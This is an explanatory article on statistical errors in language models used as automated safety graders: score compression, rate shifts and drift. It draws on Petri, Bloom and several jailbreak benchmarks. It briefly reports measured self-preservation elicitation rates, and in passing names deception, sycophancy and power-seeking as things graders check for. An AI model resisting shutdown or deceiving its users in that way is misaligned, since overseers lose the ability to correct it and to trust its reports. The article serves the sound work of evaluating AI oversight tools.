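# Score Compression and Base-Rate Drift in Language Models Used as Automated Graders

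## What automated graders do, and the rating errors first found in people

An automated grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that reads the output of another AI system and gives it a score or a verdict. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Safety testers want to know how often a model lies to its user, flatters, helps with a crime or resists being switched off. They now use a second language model to do much of the reading needed to find out.

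Graders make two systematic errors. In score compression, a grader's scores rise by less than one point for each point of true difference between outputs, so mild cases score too high and severe ones too low. In a rate shift, the grader flags a larger or smaller share of outputs than actually show the behaviour. Drift is a change in the size of the rate shift over time that occurs because a tester has replaced the grader with a newer model or reworded its instructions, while the graded outputs have stayed the same.

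Judging whether a difference is "true" requires a standard, which here is the reference label, the score or verdict against which testers check a grader. Reference labels usually come from people, who also make mistakes. Psychologists had catalogued much the same errors in human raters decades before anyone used language models as graders.

### From a transcript to a published figure

The main reason to use automated graders is the volume of text to be read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it built Petri, an open-source testing tool released in October 2025, because the range of behaviour worth checking had outgrown what researchers could test by hand. With a second tool, described in *Bloom* (2025), Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, which produced 19,200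 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need 3,200 hours to read them all. The team labelled 40 by hand to check the grader.

Simple software could not do the job either, because a keyword search can't reliably detect flattery. Gupta and colleagues recommend their tool for subjective behaviours like this. They are more cautious about using it to judge whether code works or difficult mathematics is correct, because the grader may not be capable enough to tell.

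A grader returns either a yes-or-no verdict or a score, often from 1 to 10, and testers summarize thousands of these in a single number. When they try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, for instance with the disguised requests known as jailbreaks, they report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the grader marks as successful. With scores, they can report the mean, or they can flag every output that scores at or above a chosen cut-off and report the share flagged.

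Bloom's headline figure, the "elicitation rate", is the share of conversations that the grader scores 7 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, for how strongly a behaviour appears. A researcher gives the tool a description of one behaviour, with or without example conversations. One model interprets the description and invents scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour. A model then plays the user and simulates the replies of any software tools, while the model under test responds. The grader scores each transcript, and a further model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole set. A transcript that scores 6 counts the same towards the elicitation rate as one that scores 1, though Bloom can also report the average score, which reflects the difference.

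At the launch, Anthropic charted self-preservation elicitation rates of 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.85 for the older Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.1 was also the grader, so it scored its own transcripts as well as the other models'.

Petri covers more behaviours in less depth. The researcher writes a seed instruction that briefly describes a situation. An auditor model builds the scene and converses with the model under test, for up to 30 turns by default, and a grader then scores the transcript on many dimensions at once. The *Inspect Petri* documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, lists 38 built-in dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy and "concerning". The grader scores each one from 1 to 10 and writes a justification that cites particular messages. On most dimensions a higher score is worse.

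The wording of a dimension can leave much to the grader's interpretation. *Scorer*, safety-research's original documentation of Petri's grader, includes an example that rates power-seeking from 1 to 10 but defines only the two ends of the scale, 1 as none and 10 as active attempts to acquire power. The grader has to decide what a 4 or a 7 means.

Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which is roughly a check for harmful or unintended tendencies. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

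The published figures are usually means. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seed instructions on every tested model, and three graders (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) each scored all 362 transcripts for each model. The team averaged each model's 1,086 gradings and plotted the means on a scale from 0 to 1. It added that the values are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on how many seed instructions could provoke the behaviour at all, and that number is largely arbitrary.

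This caution would apply even to a perfect grader. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* also advises readers to compare runs and distrust absolute scores, but its reason is that graders are not perfectly calibrated. It adds that they are reasonably consistent if the scoring instructions stay the same. "Not perfectly calibrated" could mean several different things that need separate names.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

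Verdicts are the simpler case. In a hypothetical example, people label 1,000 outputs and find the behaviour in 100 of them, and a grader then reads the same 1,000.

| | Behaviour present (reference label) | Behaviour absent (reference label) |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader flags** | 80 | 45 |
| **Grader does not flag** | 20 | 855 |

The true rate, or base rate, is the share of outputs that show the behaviour according to the reference label, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. The flagged rate is the share the grader marks, here 125 of 1,000, or 12.5 percent. The rate shift is the flagged rate minus the true rate, here 2.5 percentage points.

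Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the grader flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true cases, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent. Precision depends on the true rate as well as on the grader, because it is calculated from both columns of the table, while sensitivity and specificity each use only one.

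Rate shift reflects only the difference between false flags and misses. The grader above wrongly flagged 45 outputs and missed 20, so its rate shift reflects a net 25 extra flags. A grader with 20 false flags and 20 misses would have a rate shift of zero despite making 40 errors.

### What psychologists found in human raters

Describing scores requires a different vocabulary, most of which comes from the study of people who rate other people, such as officers rating soldiers, managers rating staff, and examiners marking essays. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo, the tendency of a rater who thinks well of someone overall to mark them high on every quality. Kingsbury added in 1922 that some raters mark high or low throughout, and others are afraid to make distinctions. Kneeland coined "lenient" for the high markers in 1929, and Ford added "severe" for the low ones in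 1931. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) recount this history in *Rating the Ratings* and complain that their colleagues had never settled what the words meant.

The current definitions are close to the old ones. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) defines severity as giving scores that are consistently lower than other raters' scores or benchmark ratings, and reports that the field generally considers it the most pervasive and damaging of the errors. Central tendency means scoring mostly around the midpoint of the scale; its opposite is extremity. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003), part one of a two-part guide to a statistical model of raters, also lists randomness and differential severity, which is harshness towards some of the people rated and not others.

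A severe essay marker gives scores that are too low, because high scores mean good work. On most safety scales, high scores mean bad behaviour, so a harsh grader's scores are too high. "Harshness" here means judging more adversely than the reference, whether high scores are good or bad.

Saal and colleagues grouped these rating errors by the statistic that reveals them. Level effects appear in the average score, dispersion effects in the spread of scores, and multivariate effects in how scores on different qualities vary together. Harshness and leniency are level effects, and compression is a dispersion effect. When the grader gives a verdict instead of a score, a level effect appears as a rate shift.

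Halo involves several dimensions at once, so it matches neither score compression nor base-rate drift. Petri is prone to it because one grader scores dozens of dimensions from a single transcript. But a model that deceives its user should also score high on "concerning", so a correlation between deception and "concerning" scores is, by itself, weak evidence of halo.

Central tendency is the human rating error most similar to compression. Saal and colleagues use the term only for scores that bunch around the midpoint of the scale, and call bunching around any other point "restriction of range". Compression includes both. For example, a grader that gives nearly everything a 2 or a 3, on a scale whose midpoint is elsewhere, shows restriction of range but not central tendency.

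These errors proved hard to measure. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found that the usual test for leniency compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. This test assumes that the average employee deserves a middling mark, but as they point out, employers work hard to make that untrue by hiring and training well. The assumption would be clearly wrong for a safety test in which nearly all the transcripts are harmless, because the right average on a scale from 1 to 10 would be barely above 1.

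The choice of statistic could even reverse a result. The same three researchers had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of form. The form that appeared less prone to leniency when judged by the average mark appeared more prone to it when judged by the skewness of the marks.

The same paper also warns that if several raters all assess one person and give high marks, nobody can tell whether the raters are lenient or the person is exceptional. A high mean score for a single AI model is ambiguous in the same way. A narrow spread of scores is also ambiguous, because the grader may be compressing its scores or the transcripts may really be alike.

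Comparing raters with one another doesn't reveal errors they all share. Eckes distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares a rater with other raters, from an external one, which compares the rater with benchmark scores that experts have agreed on. Eckes also notes that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. Petri 2.0's three graders allow the internal comparison, but if all three were equally harsh, it would not show this, which is why the definitions of compression and rate shift above refer to a reference label.

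Human raters also change as they work. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American secondary-school pupils take for university credit. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as the scoring went on, and others changed how they used the categories of the scale. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford) tried to detect practice effects, fatigue and a growing tendency to score near the middle of the scale in simulated ratings, so compression in human scoring can change over time, as harshness can.

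A language model does not tire as it grades. Its scoring drifts in steps, when somebody changes the model or the instructions. Its scores can also vary when it grades the same transcript more than once. When Gupta and colleagues had graders score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. This variation is the randomness on Myford and Wolfe's list, and it is neither compression nor drift.

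### The two errors as a line

Put the reference score of each transcript on the horizontal axis of a graph and the grader's score on the vertical axis, and draw the straight line that best fits the points. On a scale from 1 to 10, whose midpoint is 5.5, the line is

grader score = 5.5 + *a* + *b* × (reference score − 5.5)

A grader that matches the reference on average has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The intercept *a* measures harshness at the middle of the scale. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, every transcript scores one point too high, except those already at the top of the scale.

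The slope *b* measures compression, which occurs whenever *b* is below 1. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6, a transcript that deserves a 1 gets 2.8 on average, and one that deserves a 10 gets 8.2. Psychometricians use slopes similarly. Eckes, for example, describes a model in which the slope of each rater's expected-score curve reflects central tendency.

Textbooks usually measure the intercept at zero on the horizontal axis. That would mix up the two errors here, because the compressed grader in the last example would have an intercept of 2.2 even though it is not harsh in the middle of the scale.

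Both errors can occur together. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, the grader agrees with the reference only at 8. It scores transcripts that deserve less than 8 too high and those that deserve more too low. The scores still bunch around a point well above the middle, which is what Saal and colleagues call restriction of range.

Verdicts can be plotted the same way, with 0 for "absent" and 1 for "present". For the grader in the table, the line rises from 0.05, the share of non-cases the grader flags, to 0.80, its sensitivity. The intercept is 1 minus specificity. The slope, 0.75, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. At the true rate of 0.10, the height of the line is the flagged rate, 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125, or the 12.5 percent in the table.

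## How each error changes the reported risk

The line for verdicts gives the flagged rate at any true rate. True cases add sensitivity × true rate, and non-cases add (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + *J* × true rate

The first term, the line's intercept, is what the grader reports for a model that never shows the behaviour.

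Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, so that *J* is 0.87. When 2 percent of a model's outputs show the behaviour, the grader flags 3 + 0.87 × 2, or 4.7 percent. When 4 percent do, it flags 6.5 percent. The reported rate rises by only a little over a third when the behaviour becomes twice as common.

If 2 percent of 1,000 outputs are true cases, there are 20 cases, and the grader flags 18 of them. It also flags only 3 percent of the other 980 outputs, but that is about 29, so most of its flags are wrong.

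### Why graders overcount rare behaviour

The rate shift is zero when false flags and misses are equally numerous:

(1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) = (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives

cancelling point = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For the grader above, the two errors cancel when the true rate is 0.03 / 0.13, or 23 percent. In 1,000 outputs with that true rate, it misses 23 of the 231 cases and wrongly flags 23 of the 769 non-cases. It overcounts when the true rate is lower than this and undercounts when it is higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and gives an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, where the threshold is 75 percent. The graders in that paper mark answers as correct or incorrect, and a good model may well get more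 than 75 percent right. The true rate of a rare behaviour is far below either threshold, so both graders would overcount it.

When a behaviour is rare, almost every output is an opportunity for a false flag and hardly any is an opportunity for a miss. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, put this in a formula. They use a language model to estimate what share of views on Pinterest goes to content that breaks its rules. As a proportion of the true rate, the error in such an estimate is

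(1 − specificity) / true rate − (1 − *J*)

For any grader better than chance, the second part stays below 1, while the first grows without limit as the true rate falls toward zero. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a grader with 90 percent sensitivity that falsely flags only 0.1 percent of non-cases still reports a rate 90 percent too high. The grader with a specificity of 0.97 would report 3.1 percent at that true rate, about 31 times the truth. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their grader's instructions to minimize false flags, subject to a minimum sensitivity. They add that most false flags are borderline content, so an inflated rate still reflects something users would rather not see.

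Overcounts this large do occur. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a language model that searched British police logs for signs of vulnerability. The model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of the logs, and an adjustment based on human review lowered the estimate to 5.0 percent. Only one person did the review, but some errors were hard to dispute, such as hotel stays that the model had flagged as homelessness.

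For a grader that misses most cases, with a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99, the cancelling point drops to 1.2 percent, so the grader underreports even fairly rare behaviour. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a grader, which caught roughly a fifth of the known types of defect in conversations with transaction agents. If it made no false flags, a flagged rate of 10 percent would imply a true rate of 45 to 56 percent. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but with so low a sensitivity, that result provides almost no information about the true rate.

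### The same flagged rate from two different faults

With numeric scores, compression and harshness can both change the share of outputs above a cut-off. Suppose 1,000 transcripts have the true severities below, and one grader compresses them with a slope of 0.6 around the midpoint of 5.5. A second grader is lenient and subtracts one point from every score, down to a minimum of 1.

| True severity | Transcripts | Compressed score | Lenient score |
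|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 150 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 80 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 7 | 40 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 8 | 20 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.6 | 8 |

The true mean is 2.08, and 7 percent of transcripts should score 7 or more. Compression raises the mean to 3.45 and cuts the share at 7 or above to 3 percent. The mean then makes the model look worse than it is, while the share makes it look better, because most of the transcripts lie below the midpoint and the cut-off lies above it. With a cut-off of 4, compression would instead raise the share from 15 percent to 30 percent.

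Leniency also cuts the share of transcripts scoring 7 or above to 3 percent, but the mean falls to 1.78. The drop is only 0.30 because 700 transcripts were already at the bottom of the scale.

These two graders each flag 30 of the 70 true cases and none of the 930 others. They therefore have the same sensitivity and specificity, and checking their flags against human labels would not tell them apart. A tester who needed only this share could lower the cut-off to 6 for either grader and get the right answer.

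Any other figure needs a correction that matches the type of error. Adding a point to every lenient score above 1 restores the true severities. Compressed scores have to be stretched away from the midpoint. Adding a point to each of them brings the share at 7 or above back to 7 percent, but it also raises the mean to 4.45 and the share at 5 or above from 15 to 30 percent.

Real graders may compress scores more than the example assumes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured slopes of 0.29 to 0.44. Noise in the human labels also lowers a measured slope, but by the paper's estimate, a grader no noisier than one human rater would still have had a slope above 0.50. If a safety grader compressed scores toward the midpoint with a slope of 0.4, the transcripts that deserve a 9 would get a 6.9. The share scoring 7 or above would be zero, and the mean score would be 4.13.

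One point of leniency is not extreme either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay graders, found that different language models' average scores on the same essays were 15 to 33 percent of the scale apart, or between 1.4 and 3 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Two trained human raters differed by at most 1 percent of the scale.

The same audit found both harshness and compression in the grading of Brazilian exam essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, the automated graders scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

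A straight line only approximates how real graders compress scores. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring from 0 to 5, GPT-5's errors were concentrated at the two ends of the scale, where it turned 0s into 1s and 5s into 4s. Its errors in the middle were smaller and more balanced. The errors at the low end would especially affect a safety test in which most transcripts deserve the lowest score, because a small upward error on nearly every transcript raises the mean.

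How much a fault changes the flagged share also depends on how many outputs score close to the cut-off. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied several automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses to jailbreak attempts. One grader scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave an attack success rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. Another grader scored from 0 to 10 but put nearly every response at one end of the scale or the other, so the rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 percent as its cut-off moved.

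### When compression loses the order

Pure compression preserves the order of scores. A transcript that deserves an 8 gets 7.0 and one that deserves a 7 gets 6.4, so the worse transcript still scores higher. Anyone who knows the slope can recover the deserved scores exactly.

Rounding destroys that possibility. A grader limited to whole numbers, with the same slope of 0.6, has only six scores left for ten levels of severity:

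| True severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| After rounding | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

No later correction can separate a 9 from a 10, or a 6 from a 7. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) states more generally that if a model grading academic writing uses a narrower range of scores while the step between scores stays fixed, it can separate only texts whose true quality differs enough. In the example, two transcripts must differ by at least 1.67 points (the step of 1 divided by the slope of 0.6) to guarantee different scores.

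A finer scale helps less than expected. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three graders scored 15,406 candidate answers in several formats, and a scale from 0 to 100 carried only as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. With yes-or-no verdicts, answers tied for the top score on 77 to 78 percent of prompts. The yes-or-no format came out best on Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of rank agreement that discounts ties, but worst on measures that counted them. Ties can also make a grader look better than it is in simpler statistics. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Llama 70B scored the preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one in 92.6 percent of pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, but strictly higher in only 50.1 percent.

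Ties matter most when a tester has to choose individual outputs, such as the few worst transcripts for a person to read. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used about 20 different values and gave the same score to both answers in 67 percent of comparisons within a prompt. Also within a prompt, its scores rose by only 0.18 points for each one-point difference in the reference score. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

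The model could often distinguish between answers that it had scored equally. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it chose the better one in 78.5 percent of the pairs that were tied in its scores but not in the reference. Landesberg allows that such scores may still be useful for comparing whole models over many prompts, where individual ties matter less.

### Rankings, differences and trends

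The table shows how each error changes the figures that testers publish, assuming the grader makes the same error with every model.

| Reported figure | Score compression | Rate shift, when the behaviour is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | Mean moves towards the midpoint; share above a high cut-off falls | Flagged rate is usually too high |
| Ranking of models | Same by mean score; can change by share above a cut-off | Same by flagged rate |
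| Difference between two models | Mean difference shrinks to *b* times its true size | Rate difference shrinks to *J* times its true size |
| Trend, same grader | Flatter | Flatter, and flatter still in percentage terms |
| Trend, new grader | Mean and flagged share can jump in opposite directions | Flagged rate jumps |
| Worst case | Highest score is too low | More attempts bring more false alarms |
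| Pass/fail limit | Limit on severe scores is too easy to pass; limit on the mean is too hard | Limit can be impossible to pass |

Compression can reverse how two models rank by the share of their transcripts at or above a cut-off, even though it keeps the transcripts themselves in order. A compressed score of 7 corresponds to a true severity of 8, so a cut-off of 7 counts only transcripts that deserve an 8 or more. Suppose 6 percent of model A's transcripts deserve a 7 and another 1 percent deserve more, while for model B the figures are 1 percent and 3 percent. A has the higher true rate, 7 percent against 4 percent, but the grader reports 1 percent for A and 3 percent for B. One point of leniency has the same effect.

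Differences between models shrink for the same reason in scores and in flags. Subtracting one model's mean score from another's cancels the intercept *a* and leaves *b* times the true difference. Subtracting one flagged rate from another likewise cancels the term for false flags and leaves *J* times the true difference. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls such a grader a linear filter and argues that testers comparing models should choose the grader with the highest *J*.

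The grader with the higher *J* can be the wrong choice for estimating an absolute rate. In one of the paper's cases, the true rate is 8.3 percent and the two graders have a *J* of 0.61 and 0.49. Based on the paper's counts, the first flags 19.6 percent of outputs and the second flags 11.6 percent. The first grader preserves more of the difference between models, but the second gives a much closer estimate of any one model's rate.

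False flags can shrink the ratio between two rates much more than the difference. In the opening example, the true gap of 2 points shrinks only to 1.7, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, because the false flags add the same 3 points to both rates. Ratios stay roughly accurate if a grader makes almost no false flags and misses the same share of cases everywhere. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this reasoning. Its two graders made 3 and 1 false flags in 200 and missed many more cases, so the paper describes its overall rate as "at least" 10.91 percent but treats the odds ratios between groups as roughly sound. The argument would fail for a behaviour with a true rate of 1 percent, because 3 false flags in 200 would outnumber the true ones.

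Graders can also exaggerate a difference. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a grader and a human rater largely agreed on which versions of some code were better, but the grader scored the versions 2.8 times as far apart as the human did. The comparison covers only 20 pairs and one rater, and the paper does not assume that the human was right. Whichever of them was right, checking only whether their rankings agreed would have missed this difference.

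All this assumes the grader's error rates stay the same from model to model, which is often false. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both truly fail half the time. A grader that is 80 percent accurate on each reports a failure rate of 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. *J* is 0.6 for both, so a comparison can be unfair even when accuracy and *J* are equal.

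Wan and colleagues found that two automated graders ranked two Llama models in opposite orders under the same attack. A human annotator judged that the attack succeeded on 4.2 percent of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0 percent to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. The rates were 4.4 and 1.9 percent with the HarmBench classifier, which made Llama-3 look safer, and 3.5 and 7.7 percent with OpenAI's moderation tool, which made it look more dangerous. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 responses, nearly all of them refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the moderation tool's difference between the models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a paper that used either tool alone could have published a ranking that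 the human labels did not support.

Grader error can also reverse the order of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both graders were far worse at judging Gemma's answers (one had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen). Shrinking both models' scores equally would have narrowed Gemma's lead but not reversed it.

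A trend compares results from different dates, so it has the same weaknesses as other comparisons, and replacing the grader adds another. When the behaviour is rare, a small change in the rate of false flags can distort a trend more than a large change in the rate of misses. Suppose the true rate stays at 2 percent while specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.96. The flagged rate rises from 4.7 to 5.7 percent, which under the old grader would have meant a true rate of 3.1 percent. If specificity instead stayed at 0.97 and sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the flagged rate would fall only from 4.7 to 4.5 percent.

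Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect for this reason. When an alert goes off, they relabel the same sample and send the most influential flagged items to experts before accepting that anything has changed.

With scores, two charts of the same model can even show opposite trends. If a tester replaces the compressed grader in the 1,000-transcript example with a perfect one, the mean falls from 3.45 to 2.08 while the share at 7 or above rises from 3 to 7 percent, even though the model has not changed. Real replacements are more complicated, because *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that the zero point, the order of items and the ability to distinguish them can each change separately.

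### Worst cases and pass/fail limits

Some testers care more about the worst thing a model does than about its average score. Compression makes that behavior look less severe. With a slope of 0.6, the worst possible transcript scores 8.2, so an alarm set at 9 would never go off.

With flags, the usual worst-case figure is the share of requests for which at least one of many attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a 1 percent chance per attempt becomes about 60 percent over 90 attempts, with no improvement in the attack.

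False flags accumulate in the same way. A grader with a specificity of 0.97 has a 26 percent chance of at least one false flag in 10 attempts on a perfectly safe model, and a 94 percent chance in 90. Misses matter much less, because the grader has several chances to catch a successful attack. In the example with 90 attempts, a sensitivity of 0.90 lowers the reported risk only from 60 to 56 percent, if there are no false flags. In practice, errors on the same request may be correlated, which would slow the accumulation.

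Grader errors can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the grader's precision. The method with the highest reported rate, which tries many variations of a prompt, had the lowest adjusted rate. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

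Pass/fail limits depend on the absolute level of the scores, so the grader's errors do not cancel. In the 1,000-transcript example, the model should fail a rule that at most 5 percent of transcripts may score 7 or more, but it passes under both faulty graders. It should pass a rule that the mean must stay below 3, but it fails under the compressed grader.

The industry body MLCommons uses both absolute and relative limits. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a system earns the grade "Excellent" if the grader flags at most 0.1 percent of its responses. Each system answers 264 prompts before any attack, so a single false flag rules out that grade. A grader with a specificity of 0.97 would wrongly flag about eight responses.

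The benchmark's own grader did much worse on the responses that people had labelled, flagging 37.9 percent of the acceptable ones and missing 16.4 percent of the violations. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark. By the formula, the reported rate would then be at least 37.9 percent, but the published averages are 11.08 percent without attacks and 18.65 percent with them. The acceptable responses in the labelled set were presumably harder to judge than most. The grader's true error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, and so is the gap between the published rates and the true violation rates.

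The other grades compare a system's flagged rate with that of a reference system. "Very Good" requires at most half the reference rate, and "Poor" means at least three times as much. Maple and colleagues say this absorbs part of the error common to all systems, while errors that vary between systems may remain. Dividing by the reference rate removes the effect of a common tendency to miss violations, but not that of common false flags. Suppose the reference system has a true rate of 1 percent and the grader has the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.97 used above. The reference system's flagged rate is then 3.9 percent. A system with no violations has a flagged rate of 3 percent, more than three quarters of the reference rate, so it does not qualify for "Very Good". A system with five times the reference system's true rate has a flagged rate of 7.4 percent, less than twice the reference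 rate, so it is not graded "Poor".

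## Writing the safety policy and the scale the grader applies

A grader's sensitivity and specificity depend on both the model and its instructions. The instructions contain a safety policy, which defines what counts as a violation, and a scale for the grader's judgements. Testers set both before the grader reads any output. Changing only the wording of the policy can shift the share of flagged outputs by tens of percentage points.

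### Rewording the policy

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) changed only the policy and kept the transcripts the same. The transcripts show AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools, and they come from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public collections with human safety labels. The grader read each transcript alongside a policy of six rules, such as a ban on sharing user data without authorization, and answered "safe" or "unsafe". The main graders were four small, cheap models of the kind developers use to grade in bulk. GPT-5.4-mini graded 500 transcripts, and the other three graded 200 to 300 each.

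Three kinds of rewrite kept the policy's meaning. One changed the sentence structure, one swapped in synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), and one moved exceptions to the front. In the third kind, for example, a rule against sharing private information without verified authorization first allows sharing with verified authorization, then calls any other sharing a violation. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of the ban, its exceptions and what to decide when in doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. About 97 percent passed on the first attempt, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed.

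Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which the repeats disagreed, to account for randomness in repeated grading. Even with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero, GPT-5.4-mini's repeats disagreed 6.8 percent of the time.

They also wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six rules. In the strict one, they used absolute language and told the grader to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. In the lenient one, they told the grader to count only clear and significant violations and to lean towards "safe".

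| Grader | Repeats that disagree | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The last row shows a much larger model, which the team added to see whether capability helps. Across all five graders, switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from "unsafe" to "safe". The flagged rate fell by 32 to 70.5 percentage points. A tester who loosened a policy this much between two rounds of testing would cause the same amount of drift without changing the grader model.

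The paper's headline figure for equivalent rewrites is "up to 9.1%" above baseline, from DeepSeek with the exceptions moved, but its detailed results include a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed. For every grader, switching from strict to lenient flipped at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite. Weng and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that graders respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart.

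The number of flipped verdicts also overstates the effect on a reported rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel. But some cosmetic changes flip verdicts mostly in one direction. When the team added a version number, a review date and similar metadata to the policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed 16 of 200 verdicts to "unsafe" and 5 to "safe", a net rise of 5.5 points in the flagged rate. DeepSeek changed 9 to "unsafe" and 1 to "safe". For a behaviour with a true rate of 2 percent, a rise of 4 or 5 points would add at least twice as many flags as there are true cases.

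### Flips on clear cases, and the Judge Card

ASSEBench has two human labels for each transcript, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a transcript clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. Between 18 and 43 percent of the small graders' flips occurred on clear transcripts after an equivalent rewrite, and the team calls these flips unreasonable. In one example, an agent republished public-health material, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek answered "safe" three times under the original policy and again after a rewrite that changed the sentence structure. After a rewrite that substituted synonyms, it answered "unsafe" and said that the agent had posted copyrighted text without authorization.

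The range of 18 to 43 percent is a share of flips, not of verdicts, and it depends on the mix of transcripts and rewrites. Of the five kinds of rewrite in the experiment, two deliberately changed the policy's emphasis and three were equivalent. Two thirds of the ASSEBench transcripts that DeepSeek graded were clear, so flips scattered at random would have put 40 percent in the "unreasonable" category, close to the 43 percent observed. GPT-5.4-mini graded equal numbers of clear and ambiguous transcripts, so random scatter would have given 30 percent, compared with the 18 percent observed.

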